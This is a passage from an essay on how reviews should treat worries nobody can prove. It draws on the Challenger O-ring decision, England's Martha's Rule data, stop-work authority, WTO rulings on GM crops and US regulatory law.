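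A defender of the present level can answer the test by arguing that evolution may have found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. Bostrom and Ord doubt this for intelligence, because a bigger brain needs more food, which used to be scarce. A defender can also argue that the disruption of changing may outweigh the benefit. Bostrom and Ord accept that this could justify keeping the old units of measurement in the United States, even though metric units are better, and leaving everyone's height alone, because clothes and buildings suit people of the present size. For intelligence, they reply that schools would have to adapt only once, whereas the benefit would be permanent.

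They designed the *double reversal test* to take such costs into account:

1. A poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. A safe treatment would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Should people take the treatment?
2. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they have ever been. Should they put more poison in the water to stay as they are?
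3. If the answers are yes and no, people are choosing to let intelligence rise above its original level, whatever it costs to adapt.
4. So there is a strong case for raising intelligence even if there had never been any poison.

This argument is ingenious, and it is hard to answer if the only worry is what a cleverer population would be like, but it works less well against worries about the treatment itself. By the time people reach the second question, they have already paid for the treatment and watched its side effects for years, while someone considering it today has done neither. Bostrom and Ord avoid this difficulty by assuming that the treatment is safe and affordable, but few people who object to a real technology would grant that.

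Unknown risks may also justify keeping things as they are. Bostrom and Ord reply that unknown consequences can be good as well as bad, and that an early human ancestor could hardly have foreseen music or literature. That is true, but the possible harm may be larger than the possible benefit. If a change is equally likely to make things better by 1 or worse by 10, its expected effect is a loss of 4.5, even if nobody thinks the present state is ideal. Bostrom and Ord accept this reasoning in principle but deny that it applies to intelligence, which could also help people deal with dangers such as pandemics.

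Clarke (2016) argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they think. One limit is that the test needs something that can go up or down. The length of the handover can, so the manager can ask the reviewer whether forty minutes would be better than twenty and, if not, why twenty is right. She might answer that wards have tried longer and shorter handovers and settled on twenty minutes, which would be a good reply if it is true. The choice between talking and using a form has no such scale, so there he could ask whether she would introduce twenty minutes of talk if the hospital had always used the form.

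### The same unease, twice

Suppose the reviewer first varies the plan. She imagines the outgoing nurse reading the form aloud and leaving, and is as uneasy as before. When she imagines a five-minute phone call after the form, the unease almost disappears, so it seems to be about whether the incoming nurse can ask questions. In a premortem, she pictures a patient getting a painkiller twice because the form said "given" without a time and the nurse who wrote it had gone home.

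This could still be an invented reason, so the committee checks it. Observers follow 200 patients through spoken handovers, while the outgoing nurses also fill in the form for each of them. A question from the nurse coming on improves the care of ten patients, and for six of those ten the form doesn't contain the answer. The reviewer can now argue:

1. At about 3 per cent of patient handovers, a question improves the patient's care and the form would not have supplied the answer.
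2. Under the plan, nobody can ask questions.
3. A short phone call would let nurses ask them and would still save most of the twenty minutes.
4. So the hospital should adopt the form only with a phone call.

The manager can challenge the count, or propose a better form and test it on another 200 patients. He can't accuse her of clinging to the old handover, because she no longer defends it and would introduce the call even if the hospital had always used the form. If he wants to try the form without a call on a second ward, they can each forecast the number of reports of missing information. The committee doesn't need to know whether questions were what bothered her when she first read the plan.

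Now suppose the same reviewer starts with the same feeling, but it persists whether she imagines adding a phone call or keeping the spoken handover alongside the form. It disappears when she imagines that a senior nurse she admires wrote the identical plan. She distrusts the manager, so she looks up his four earlier plans, and all of them worked.

Her premortem produces plenty of reasons the form might fail, as premortems do, but the trial ward had already checked the likely ones. The observers find one patient in 200 whose care improved because of a question, and the form contained the answer. When the chair asks for forecasts, she gives the same figures as the manager for both the first three months and the next five years. She also says she would not object to the form if it worked.

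She should drop the objection, even if the feeling stays, because she has found that her unease depends on who wrote the plan, and his record gives her no reason to trust the plan less. She should also tell the committee, since some members may have raised their estimate from 5 per cent to 14 because of her unease and now have reason to return it to 5.

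## What should a safety review do with a worry nobody can prove?

The hospital committee had time to send observers round the wards before deciding about the form, but the engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had only one evening. NASA, the American space agency, planned to launch the shuttle on the morning of 28 January 1986 with seven people on board. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C), far colder than at any earlier launch.

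A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments, with the second as a backup in case the first leaked. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, feared that cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal the joint in time. He later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that it would be like plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

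Boisjoly had some evidence for this. In January 1985 a shuttle had launched with its O-rings at about 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any launch until then, and hot gas had got past the first ring in two joints. When he inspected the boosters afterwards, the grease between the rings was black.

That evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah spent more than two hours on the telephone with NASA officials in Alabama and Florida. When somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, but he knew conditions were "away from goodness in the current data base". Somebody else pointed out that gas had also leaked at a launch in October 1985, when the temperature was 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that the colder launch had leaked much more. When they asked him for data again, he had nothing to add, and said he had been trying since October to get measurements of how well the rubber springs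 back.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the reasoning. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and their discussion lasted half an hour.

During that half hour the engineer Arnold Thompson sketched the joint for the managers again, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the senior executive in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead. The next morning a joint in the right-hand booster leaked, the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and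 everyone on board died.

### Having to prove that it would fail

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its claim to be ready to fly. But that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

The burden of proof mattered because the engineers were, in Lund's words, "concerned with the unknown". Nobody knew how far below 53°F it was safe to launch. That uncertainty was enough to keep the shuttle on the ground if Thiokol had to show that the boosters were ready, but it counted for almost nothing if the engineers had to show that the boosters would fail.

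Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out how odd that second demand was. Boisjoly thought he had to prove that all the seals would fail, but even in the disaster itself, five of the six joints of that kind held.

Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager who worked on the joints, still thinks the demand was impossible to meet. He told The Public's Radio in 2026 that the engineers were saying only that the cold increased the risk significantly, whereas to prove the launch unsafe "you have to show that it's going to fail". He had earlier described the call as much like an ordinary review of whether the shuttle was ready, so people's memories of who had to prove what may have become more definite over time.

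Mulloy remembered it differently. He testified that he always probed a contractor's reasoning, and that nobody at NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider. NASA had no temperature limit for the joints. As he saw it, Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and under that limit the shuttle might not fly until April. He also had some evidence, since O-rings had sealed at 30°F in two tests, though in a special rig rather than a real joint. Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before earlier launches, and that anyone who wanted to speak could have.

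The right to object without proof does little good if the people who hold it have come to think they need proof. NASA's formal rule had not changed that evening. Hardy had said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its first answer, with no further proof. The engineers had to convince only four executives at their own company. But those executives had heard an important customer reject Thiokol's advice. The company's $800 million contract was up for renewal that year, and it included a $10 million penalty for any launch delay that the boosters caused.

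Nobody can prove absolutely that a rocket is safe, either, so a workable rule has to require less, for example that conditions stay within the range in which the equipment has been tested. Thiokol's limit of 53°F was a weak version of this rule, because test motors had fired without trouble when their O-rings were a few degrees colder.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, made a better case against launching. As he understood it, Thiokol had qualified the motor only for temperatures between 40 and 90°F. He could see why NASA might dispute a limit of 53°F, but not why it would accept a launch below 40. Mulloy replied that the 40° limit referred to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55. McDonald called this "asinine", because such a mass of fuel would cool by only a few degrees even after several hours at a hundred below zero.

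McDonald's argument didn't depend on a theory about cold and leaks, so the leak at 75°F didn't weaken it. But he made it to NASA officials in Florida while Thiokol's managers were talking privately in Utah, so the people who were changing their minds didn't hear it.

### Would a better chart have won?

The *Challenger* engineers had much more than a gut feeling, although people often tell the story as a victory for one. They could explain how cold might cause a leak, and they had photographs of the soot. In 1985 Thompson had also squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then drawn the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes.

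The engineers had no estimate of how likely the joints were to fail at 26°F. So *Challenger* is strong evidence that a review can go wrong by dismissing worries that people can explain but can't measure, though it is much weaker evidence for trusting worries that nobody can explain. We also can't learn from one disaster how often engineers have worried before a launch and been wrong.

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, who writes about how to present data, blamed the engineers' charts. He complained that none of the 13 plotted damage against temperature for every flight, and that they left out the flights with no damage. He drew the missing graph, which showed damage rising steeply as the temperature fell, and argued that nobody who saw it would have dared to launch.

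The engineers' defenders, including Boisjoly, reply that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart. They knew the O-ring temperatures for only two of the earlier flights. Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures in September 1985, along with much else, but nobody had supplied them. The defenders add that Tufte mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and that he combined several kinds of damage into one score when the engineers were worried mainly about gas getting past the rings.

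The defenders have the better case about blame, but Tufte is right that the undamaged flights mattered. Figures compiled by investigators after the accident show O-ring damage in all four launches below 65°F and in only three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. NASA had asked Boisjoly for this sort of number, and somebody with access to the launch records could have calculated it in a day or two if the worry had prompted them to look.

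It is hard to know whether the graph would have changed anyone's mind. The graph would also have shown the leak at 75°F, which weakened both the case that cold was to blame and the case that the joint was safe in any weather.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the disaster and, in 1996, called what she found the "normalization of deviance". NASA had known since 1981 that gas could get past the O-rings, but it kept flying because the leaks hadn't yet caused a disaster, and people came to regard them as normal. In her account, NASA's engineers also expected numbers to support any claim, and a judgement based on looking at soot did not meet that standard.

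The safe landings were weaker evidence than they seemed. If every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 flights in a row would still succeed about 38 per cent of the time. Burned grease between the O-rings was also a warning, even when the flight landed safely.

Most of the people with the final say never heard the worry. That night Mulloy spoke to the official above him in the launch chain about the weather at sea but not about the O-rings, because he thought Thiokol and his own office had settled the matter. General Kutyna, a member of the commission, told Mulloy that if he himself had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

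NASA then changed its procedures so that a contractor's objections would reach the launch team. In 2003 another shuttle, *Columbia*, broke up on its way home, killing seven more people. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch, and engineers had asked for photographs of the wing in orbit. Managers did not pursue the request, partly because nobody had shown that the photographs were necessary, which was hard to show without seeing the wing. According to The Public's Radio, the investigators partly blamed organisational barriers that "stifled professional differences of opinion".

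### What a delay would have cost

Every shuttle flight was dangerous, so the useful comparison was between launching in the morning and waiting for a warmer day. Suppose waiting would reduce the chance of disaster by *r*, a disaster would do harm *D*, and the delay would do harm *L*. Waiting is worthwhile when *rD* is greater than *L*. If losing the shuttle and its crew would be a thousand times as bad as losing a day or two, NASA should have waited if the cold added more than one in a thousand to the chance of disaster.

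Boisjoly could not say how likely the joints were to fail. It would have helped if someone at NASA had worked out how much extra risk would justify a delay, and then asked him whether the cold was likely to add more than that. He could probably have answered, because people who can't estimate a risk can often say whether it is above or below a given number.

A short delay was also ordinary. NASA had called off a launch that same day because of crosswinds. When Mulloy talked about April, he was thinking of a permanent rule against launching below 53°F, which would have been expensive and which the evidence didn't clearly support. But NASA could have postponed one launch without adopting that rule, and used the time to look up the temperatures Boisjoly had asked for.

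Mulloy's worry has some merit, because delays add up. If some engineer feels uneasy before every launch and each worry causes a day's delay, the shuttle will seldom fly, and people will stop taking the delays seriously. Reviewers who listen to unproved worries therefore need a way to deal with most of them quickly.

### Martha's Rule

Hospitals in England now have such a system. It is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 after injuring her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle. Her family had raised concerns that she was getting worse, and a coroner later ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

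NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) describes the three parts of the rule. Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Any member of staff who thinks a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding can ask a different team for a review. Patients and their families can ask for the same review without knowing what is wrong or proving that anything is, usually by ringing a number the hospital advertises.

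Hospitals received 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026. The reviewing teams judged that 32 per cent of the calls concerned acute deterioration, a rapid worsening of the patient's health.

| Who called | Calls | About acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |

Calls from staff were about twice as likely as calls from families to concern real deterioration. But a hospital that took calls only from staff would have turned away nearly three quarters of the calls about deteriorating patients. It can make sense to listen to people who are usually mistaken when a review takes few resources.

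Nearly two thousand times, hospital staff who thought a patient was getting worse called the helpline to reach another team. In NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), Martha's parents take such calls as evidence that hierarchy, poor communication and some doctors' dislike of being challenged affect hospital care every day. When managers overruled Thiokol's engineers, nobody gave the engineers a similar way to put their case to the NASA officials who would decide about the launch.

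Of the 4,336 calls about deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for instance to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to some other change in treatment. In the remaining 42 per cent, the reviewers recorded their advice and changed nothing.

NHS England also compares the calls with early warning scores, which hospitals calculate from measurements such as heart rate and temperature. From June 2025 to March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration. In 81 per cent of these cases, the score would not have triggered a review. Of those patients, 69 per cent were later transferred or had their treatment changed. NHS England concludes that Martha's Rule is finding patients whose needs the score would have missed.

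### How much the figures prove

The 81 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks. Staff are supposed to call for help anyway when a patient's score is high enough, so the family usually has no need to ring. Most calls would then concern patients with low scores even if the scoring system worked very well. The other 19 per cent are at least as worrying, because in those 439 cases the score was already high enough to trigger a review and somebody still felt the need to call.

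"Other change in treatment" is also a broad category that includes operations, blood tests, scans and changes in nursing care. Doctors called to a bedside because someone is worried may well order a test even if the patient doesn't need one. Some of these patients would have got the same treatment a few hours later without the call, but no one can tell how many because there was no control group of similar hospitals without the rule.

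We also can't calculate a likelihood ratio from these calls, because we don't know how many patients deteriorated without anyone ringing. We can calculate one for the Melbourne hospitals because they asked every family whether their child was getting worse. NHS England warns that it didn't collect the data for statistical comparisons of the different ways of raising an alarm. The warning is sensible, but it doesn't fit well with NHS England's conclusion about the scores.

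The share of calls about deterioration has fallen. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme July 2025* (2025) put it at 41 per cent, compared with the later figure of 32 per cent. The monthly figures suggest a sharper change. Between the first nine months and the next ten, calls about deterioration rose from about 217 a month to about 239, even though many more hospitals had joined. All other calls rose from about 250 a month to nearly 690. Part of this change may only reflect how staff sorted the calls, because hospitals began using a new reporting form in June 2025, just when the change appears.

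A nurse whose team answers such calls, writing anonymously in Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), has noticed the change too. The nurse describes a local service that worked in the same way for years and took five to ten calls a month, mostly from people with real fears about a patient. As the national scheme became better known, more people rang about complaints and waiting times. Healthwatch Swindon's *Martha's Rule* (2026) suggests that confusion about the rule is one reason. Only 43 per cent of the 115 people surveyed had heard of it, and many confused it with other services, such as the one that handles patients' complaints.

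Calls that aren't about deterioration can still be useful. More than a third of them raised a clinical problem, such as a late test or a mistake with medicines, and about another third were about poor communication. But a specialist nurse sorting out a discharge date can't be at the bedside of a patient who is getting worse. The nurse's remedy is a separate route for other concerns, which seems better than making it harder to call.

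The evidence about unequal access is mixed. The NIHR Policy Research Unit's *Martha's Rule in Action* (2026) introduces an interim study of three hospitals, which found that the people who most need the rule may find it hardest to use, including isolated patients, people with poor literacy and people who struggle with English. In a survey of 2,047 people for the same study, 32 per cent knew about the rule, and those with a higher education were four times as likely to know.

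Patients from the poorest fifth of areas account for 25.8 per cent of the calls about deterioration but 21.3 per cent of hospital care. This may mean the rule reaches poorer patients well. It could also mean they are sicker, or that staff are less likely to listen to them, in which case they might need to call even more often than they do.

The government has expanded the scheme without waiting for answers. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026) announced that extension in June, and Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that every emergency department is to have the rule by March 2028. Seven hospital trusts tried it in their emergency departments first. They took 69 calls in about six months and needed no extra clinical staff. By July 2026 the national total had passed 19,000 calls, with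 a record 1,678 in that month.

NIHR's three-year *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* has begun. It will examine deaths, admissions to intensive care, staff workload, costs and unintended consequences across 221 hospital sites. Nobody yet knows whether the rule saves lives overall, but it very probably helps some patients, since a few went straight from a call to surgery or intensive care.

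### Letting worry start a review but not settle it

Under Martha's Rule, worry can trigger a review. A mother who calls the number can have a specialist examine her son, but the specialist decides from that examination whether to move him to intensive care. In two out of five calls about deterioration, the specialist decides to change nothing.

This arrangement avoids the problem Boisjoly faced. At Thiokol, the worry had no effect unless it was strong enough to stop the launch. Thiokol had suggested a delay in an earlier call that day, and McDonald argued for one again that night, but the worry was not enough to secure even a delay. A worried person usually can't supply the evidence for a big decision, because the review is meant to find that evidence. *Columbia*'s engineers were in the same position when they needed the evidence from photographs to justify their request for them.

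A review can therefore start on little evidence, as long as it takes little time. Under Martha's Rule, roughly one call in 23 led to a transfer. The scheme is worth running if getting one patient to specialist care sooner is worth more than the time spent on 23 reviews, and if those patients would not have got there just as fast without it.

It matters who does the review. Under Martha's Rule, a different team does it, one that has not already told the family there is nothing to worry about. Mulloy had approved earlier flights despite the leaks and had lifted a formal launch restriction six times in a row, so finding the joints unsafe would have meant finding against his own decisions. Thiokol's executives had a contract to protect. None of this shows that they were dishonest, but a reviewer with less at stake would have found it easier to take the soot seriously.

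The person who raised the worry also needs an answer. The interim study concluded that hospitals need to tell patients more clearly what they have done in response to a call. A caller who hears nothing can't learn whether her worry was justified, so her judgement doesn't improve, and she may not bother to ring next time. Telling her what the reviewers checked also closes the review. If she is still worried afterwards, she can ask for another review, but the reviewers can fairly expect her to point to something new, even if only that the patient looks worse than he did an hour ago.

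### Stopping first and asking afterwards

Many oil companies, building firms and nuclear sites give a worried person more power than Martha's Rule does. Under *stop-work authority*, any worker can halt a job that looks dangerous. The worker tells a supervisor, the people involved look into the concern, and the job resumes once they have fixed the problem or found none. Employers usually promise not to punish anyone who stops a job in good faith and is mistaken.

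When a pause takes a few minutes and an accident could kill someone, it is reasonable to pause a job because of an unproven worry until people can find out whether the job is dangerous. Toyota found a way to reduce the disruption further. A worker on its assembly line who notices a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that worker's section.

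People who have the authority to stop a job don't always use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had it in 2010, but nobody stopped the job when a pressure test gave readings that should have alarmed them. The well blew out and eleven people died. Stopping a job is embarrassing if nothing turns out to be wrong, and everyone can see who stopped it.

Thiokol's engineers also had a chance to speak. When the company's managers came back on the line and recommended launching, Stanley Reinartz of NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Russell told The Public's Radio that he feels most guilty about this moment, because he could have said there was a dissenting view. Boisjoly had already said all he could to his own managers, and he accepted that the decision was theirs.

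Reinartz's question was a poor way to find out what the engineers thought, because they could answer it only by contradicting their own bosses in front of a customer. Asking each engineer by name whether he would launch would have been better. Boisjoly testified that nobody polled him. If someone had, NASA would have learned that the engineers in the room still opposed the launch. William Lucas, one of NASA's senior managers, told the commission that he would have objected if he had known this.

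People also watch what happens to those who speak up. McDonald told the commission about Thiokol's original recommendation after NASA's witnesses had left it out. Thiokol demoted him, and reversed the demotion only after members of Congress threatened to block it from ever getting another NASA contract. Colleagues who saw that would have had little reason to trust a promise not to punish people.

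### When stopping is dangerous

Stop-work authority is based on the assumption that stopping a job is safe. *Challenger* could have stood on its launch pad for another day, but stopping an aeroplane halfway down a runway can be dangerous. At low speed, a captain will abandon a take-off for almost any fault. Above roughly 80 to 100 knots, the captain stops only for something grave, such as a fire or a failed engine. Before the flight, the crew works out a speed called V1, above which the aircraft may not be able to stop before the runway ends. Past that speed, they take off even if an engine has failed and deal with the problem in the air.

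The pilots' rule follows from the same arithmetic as the committee's. The more people lose by stopping, the more likely trouble has to be before they should stop. Vague unease may therefore be a good reason to stay at the gate but a very bad reason to brake at 150 knots.

Pilots also settle these limits before the plane starts moving, when nobody is frightened or in a hurry. Other organisations could do the same by deciding in advance when a worry can stop the work and when it can only start a check. A nurse who feels uneasy during an operation can ask the surgeon to pause for a recount of the instruments, but the team can't leave the patient on the table while it looks into her unease.

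If work has no safe stopping point, a worry may still justify making it less dangerous as it continues, such as by slowing down, bringing in a second person or keeping the old system running alongside the new one. People planning something hard to stop have a strong reason to invite objections early, while they are still easy to act on.

The hospital committee can act on the reviewer's unease with the least disruption before any ward changes its handover. If she speaks up after every ward has switched to the form, the committee shouldn't order a return to spoken handovers in the middle of a shift, since the nurses who know the patients may already have gone home. It could have a senior nurse check the forms that night, and bring back spoken handovers at the next change of shift if the check finds something wrong.

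## When must regulators give reasons for refusing a technology?

The hospital committee can delay the form because one nurse is uneasy, without having to explain why to anyone outside the hospital. A government that keeps a company's product off the market may have to justify its decision to a court or to other governments. Laws differ greatly on whether public unease is an acceptable reason, from those that give it no weight to those that let it decide the matter, provided that officials don't call it a safety concern.

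### Genetically modified crops at the WTO

The SPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on food safety and on animal and plant health, sets one of the strictest standards. A member that restricts a product to protect health must base the restriction on a risk assessment. If scientists know too little to make one, the member may restrict the product provisionally, but it must then look for the missing evidence and reconsider the restriction within a reasonable time.

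WTO members may still aim for no risk at all, and they may rely on respected scientists who hold a minority view. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted both points in two 1998 rulings. But a country needs evidence of an actual risk. Scientists can never prove that a food is completely safe, and the Appellate Body held that this remaining doubt does not justify a ban. In the earlier arithmetic, each country chooses its own threshold but must produce some evidence about *p*.

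In June 1999 five European governments announced that they would block approvals of new genetically modified (GM) crops until the European Union had rules for labelling and tracing them. Approvals stopped for several years, though the EU never formally adopted a moratorium and later denied having one. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003, and a panel ruled on the case, *EC–Biotech*, in 2006.

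The panel found that a moratorium had existed in practice and had caused undue delay. It also ruled against six countries, among them France, Germany and Austria, that had banned particular crops the EU had already approved. The EU defended these bans as provisional measures under scientific uncertainty. But its own scientific committees had assessed the crops, reviewed the countries' reasons for banning them, and kept their original conclusions. The panel concluded that there was enough evidence for a risk assessment and that the bans were not based on one. It did not decide whether GM crops are safe.

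The finding about delay bars a regulator with no good reason to refuse an application from leaving it undecided indefinitely. Under this ruling, a gut-feeling objection can justify taking some time to look for evidence, but after that the regulator has to decide.

Europeans worried about more than the safety of GM crops. Some disliked the power of seed companies, and others thought the crops unnatural. The SPS Agreement covers only restrictions meant to protect against health risks, so a government with a moral objection has to rely on the WTO's general trade rules, which allow restrictions needed to protect public morals. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that the EU could in principle ban seal products on this ground, because Europeans objected to how hunters killed the seals. The EU still lost part of the case because its exemption for Inuit hunters in practice favoured Greenland over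 Canada. So a government may do better to admit that its objection is moral than to present it as a health concern, but it then has to apply the restriction evenly.

### Refusing a crop without a safety reason

The EU later gave its members a way to refuse GM crops without disputing the science. While the EU is considering a crop, Directive 2015/412 lets a government ask, without giving reasons, for its territory to be excluded from the approval. If the company objects, the government can still ban cultivation, but it must give "compelling grounds". The directive lists several, including land use, agricultural policy, effects on the local economy and keeping GM material out of other crops. A government may also cite public policy, but not as its only ground, and no ground may contradict the EU's assessment of the environmental risk.

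Seventeen countries, along with Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia, used a transitional version of this procedure in 2015. It covered crops awaiting approval and MON 810, an insect-resistant maize that was the only GM crop EU farmers were then growing. The makers of these crops did not object, so the governments never had to produce a compelling ground. Monsanto, which made MON 810, had little reason to object because it had already announced in 2013 that it was giving up on new approvals for growing GM crops in Europe.

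This arrangement is more honest than the bans the WTO panel condemned, because a government no longer has to pretend that it has found a danger. But farmers who want to grow the maize lose out, and they never get a reason they can challenge. The directive also doesn't affect trade, so a country can refuse to grow GM crops while its farmers feed their animals on imported GM soya. That makes sense if the objection is to what happens in its own fields, but less sense if people think that altering a plant's genes is wrong in itself.

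### Seat belts and "substantial uncertainty"

American agencies have less freedom. In 1977 the US government ordered carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or with seat belts that fasten themselves. In 1981, under a new president, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cancelled the order before it took effect. The agency said it could no longer be sure the rule would save many lives, because most carmakers planned to use automatic belts that drivers could permanently detach. Insurance companies sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had acted arbitrarily.

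The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. A decision fails this test if the agency relies on factors Congress did not mean it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone, which it had not discussed. Five also thought it had dismissed detachable belts too quickly, since a belt that fastens itself stays in use until someone detaches it.

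The agency defended cancelling the rule by saying it had doubts. The Court accepted that agencies often have to act on incomplete evidence, but it would not accept "substantial uncertainty" alone as a reason. The agency had to explain what evidence it had and why it was cancelling the rule before looking for more.

An agency's lawyers also cannot rescue a decision by offering a better reason in court. The hospital committee can ignore whether a reason actually produced the reviewer's feeling, because the committee will make the decision itself. But Congress gave the agency the choice, so a court that accepted new reasons would have to guess whether they would have led the agency to the same decision. In practice, the agency can usually write a better explanation afterwards and reach the same result, so the rule improves the record more reliably than it changes the decision.

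The burden of proof also affects how hard it is to give a reason. The traffic agency was cancelling a rule, so it had to make a case. An agency that licenses medicines can refuse one by pointing to a gap in the company's trials, because American law requires the company to show that its drug is safe and effective. An official who feels uneasy about a drug therefore only has to find what the company hasn't shown, which is much easier than what the *Challenger* engineers thought they had to do.

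### Ethics boards

Boards that review research on human subjects have a similar duty to give reasons, but hardly anyone reviews those reasons. Under the US federal regulations known as the Common Rule, a board that rejects a study must state its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. No official at the university or hospital may approve the study over the board's objection, and researchers seldom have anywhere else to appeal.

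The Common Rule also limits which reasons count. A board weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefits, but it is not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the findings, such as effects on public policy. A member who shared Kass's repugnance at cloning could not properly reject a study because of what cloning might do to family life. She could still look harder than usual for a fault in the consent form.

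The psychiatrist Robert Klitzman interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of these boards for *The Ethics Police?* (2015). Some told him that they relied on gut feeling to weigh risks against benefits, since the regulations give them no formula. When boards disagreed about the same study, their members often attributed the difference to the values of the local community. Klitzman thought that the members' personalities and the institution's past troubles often mattered more. If he is right, board members sometimes cite community values to justify reactions that had another cause.

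Interviews can't show how often this happens, or whether the feelings were right, but other research has found that boards' judgements differ widely. In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues described sending one study, which only observed ordinary medical care, to the boards of 43 American veterans' clinics. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, thirty-one gave it a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. The clinics' patients cannot have differed enough to explain this. Each board's written reasons could have been sensible, so a reader would have had to compare the decisions to see the problem. This is a good argument for making boards publish their decisions.

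### Fear, fairness and the airbag

These rules leave open whether officials should want emotion out of their decisions. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argues that emotion often misleads people about risk. He says people judge a danger by how easily they can picture it and give too little weight to how probable it is. The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), for example, asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1 per cent chance and $10 for a 99 per cent chance. When the threat was losing $20, the answers were $1 and $18, which match the difference in probability much more closely.

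Sunstein's remedy is cost-benefit analysis. He wants officials to estimate how many people a rule would save, how many it would harm and what it would cost before they respond to public fear. He does not think the totals should always settle the matter, but they should help officials notice when they are about to spend heavily on a vivid danger and neglect a less vivid one.

The Dutch philosopher Sabine Roeser thinks this approach leaves out much of what people are right to care about. In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), she argues that emotions such as sympathy and indignation help people see the moral features of a risk, such as whether those in danger agreed to it and whether someone else benefits. One technology may be much less fair than another that kills the same number of people a year. Roeser accepts that emotions can be mistaken and wants people to examine them together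 with the figures. But she thinks an expert who feels nothing about a risk is badly placed to judge whether it is acceptable.

Airbags, which the government eventually required, are a good test of both views. The traffic agency estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives in the United States by 2017. Airbags also killed more than 290 people, most of them children, in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. They have saved far more people than they have killed, so a parent who disconnected every airbag in the car after seeing one death on the news would have made the mistake Sunstein describes.

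Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff (2003) asked people to choose between two cars. In a serious crash, the driver of the first had a 2 per cent chance of dying. The driver of the second had a 1 per cent chance, plus a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by the airbag itself. Most people chose the first car, which suggests that many would accept almost twice the risk of death to avoid being killed by something meant to protect them. It is hard to see what moral insight would justify this choice, since the same person takes the risk and gets the benefit.

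In 1997 Elisa Braver and colleagues found that passenger airbags reduced deaths among front-seat passengers overall, but that a child under ten in that seat was 34 per cent more likely to die in a frontal crash if the car had one. This was partly because the government tested airbags with an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, and an airbag has to inflate with great force to stop someone that size. So small children, who had no say in it, bore a risk that came from protecting men who wouldn't fasten their belts.

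Indignation at the children's deaths seems entirely justified, and the overall total would never have prompted it. But nobody could have known about the children without counting deaths by age, which is the kind of work Sunstein wants officials to do. He could also reply that a good cost-benefit analysis can show who gains and who loses, though an analyst has to think of looking, and is more likely to do so after hearing from an angry parent. The government responded by allowing weaker airbags, and off switches for people at particular risk, which kept most of the benefit. Fear alone would have favoured getting rid of airbags, and officials looking only at the totals would have had reason to leave them as they were.

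### Who has to prove it

In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein mainly argues against the *precautionary principle*, roughly the idea that governments should act against a possible danger before scientists have proved it. The principle is easier to understand as a rule about who bears the burden of proof than as a rule about how cautious to be, which is how people often treat it.

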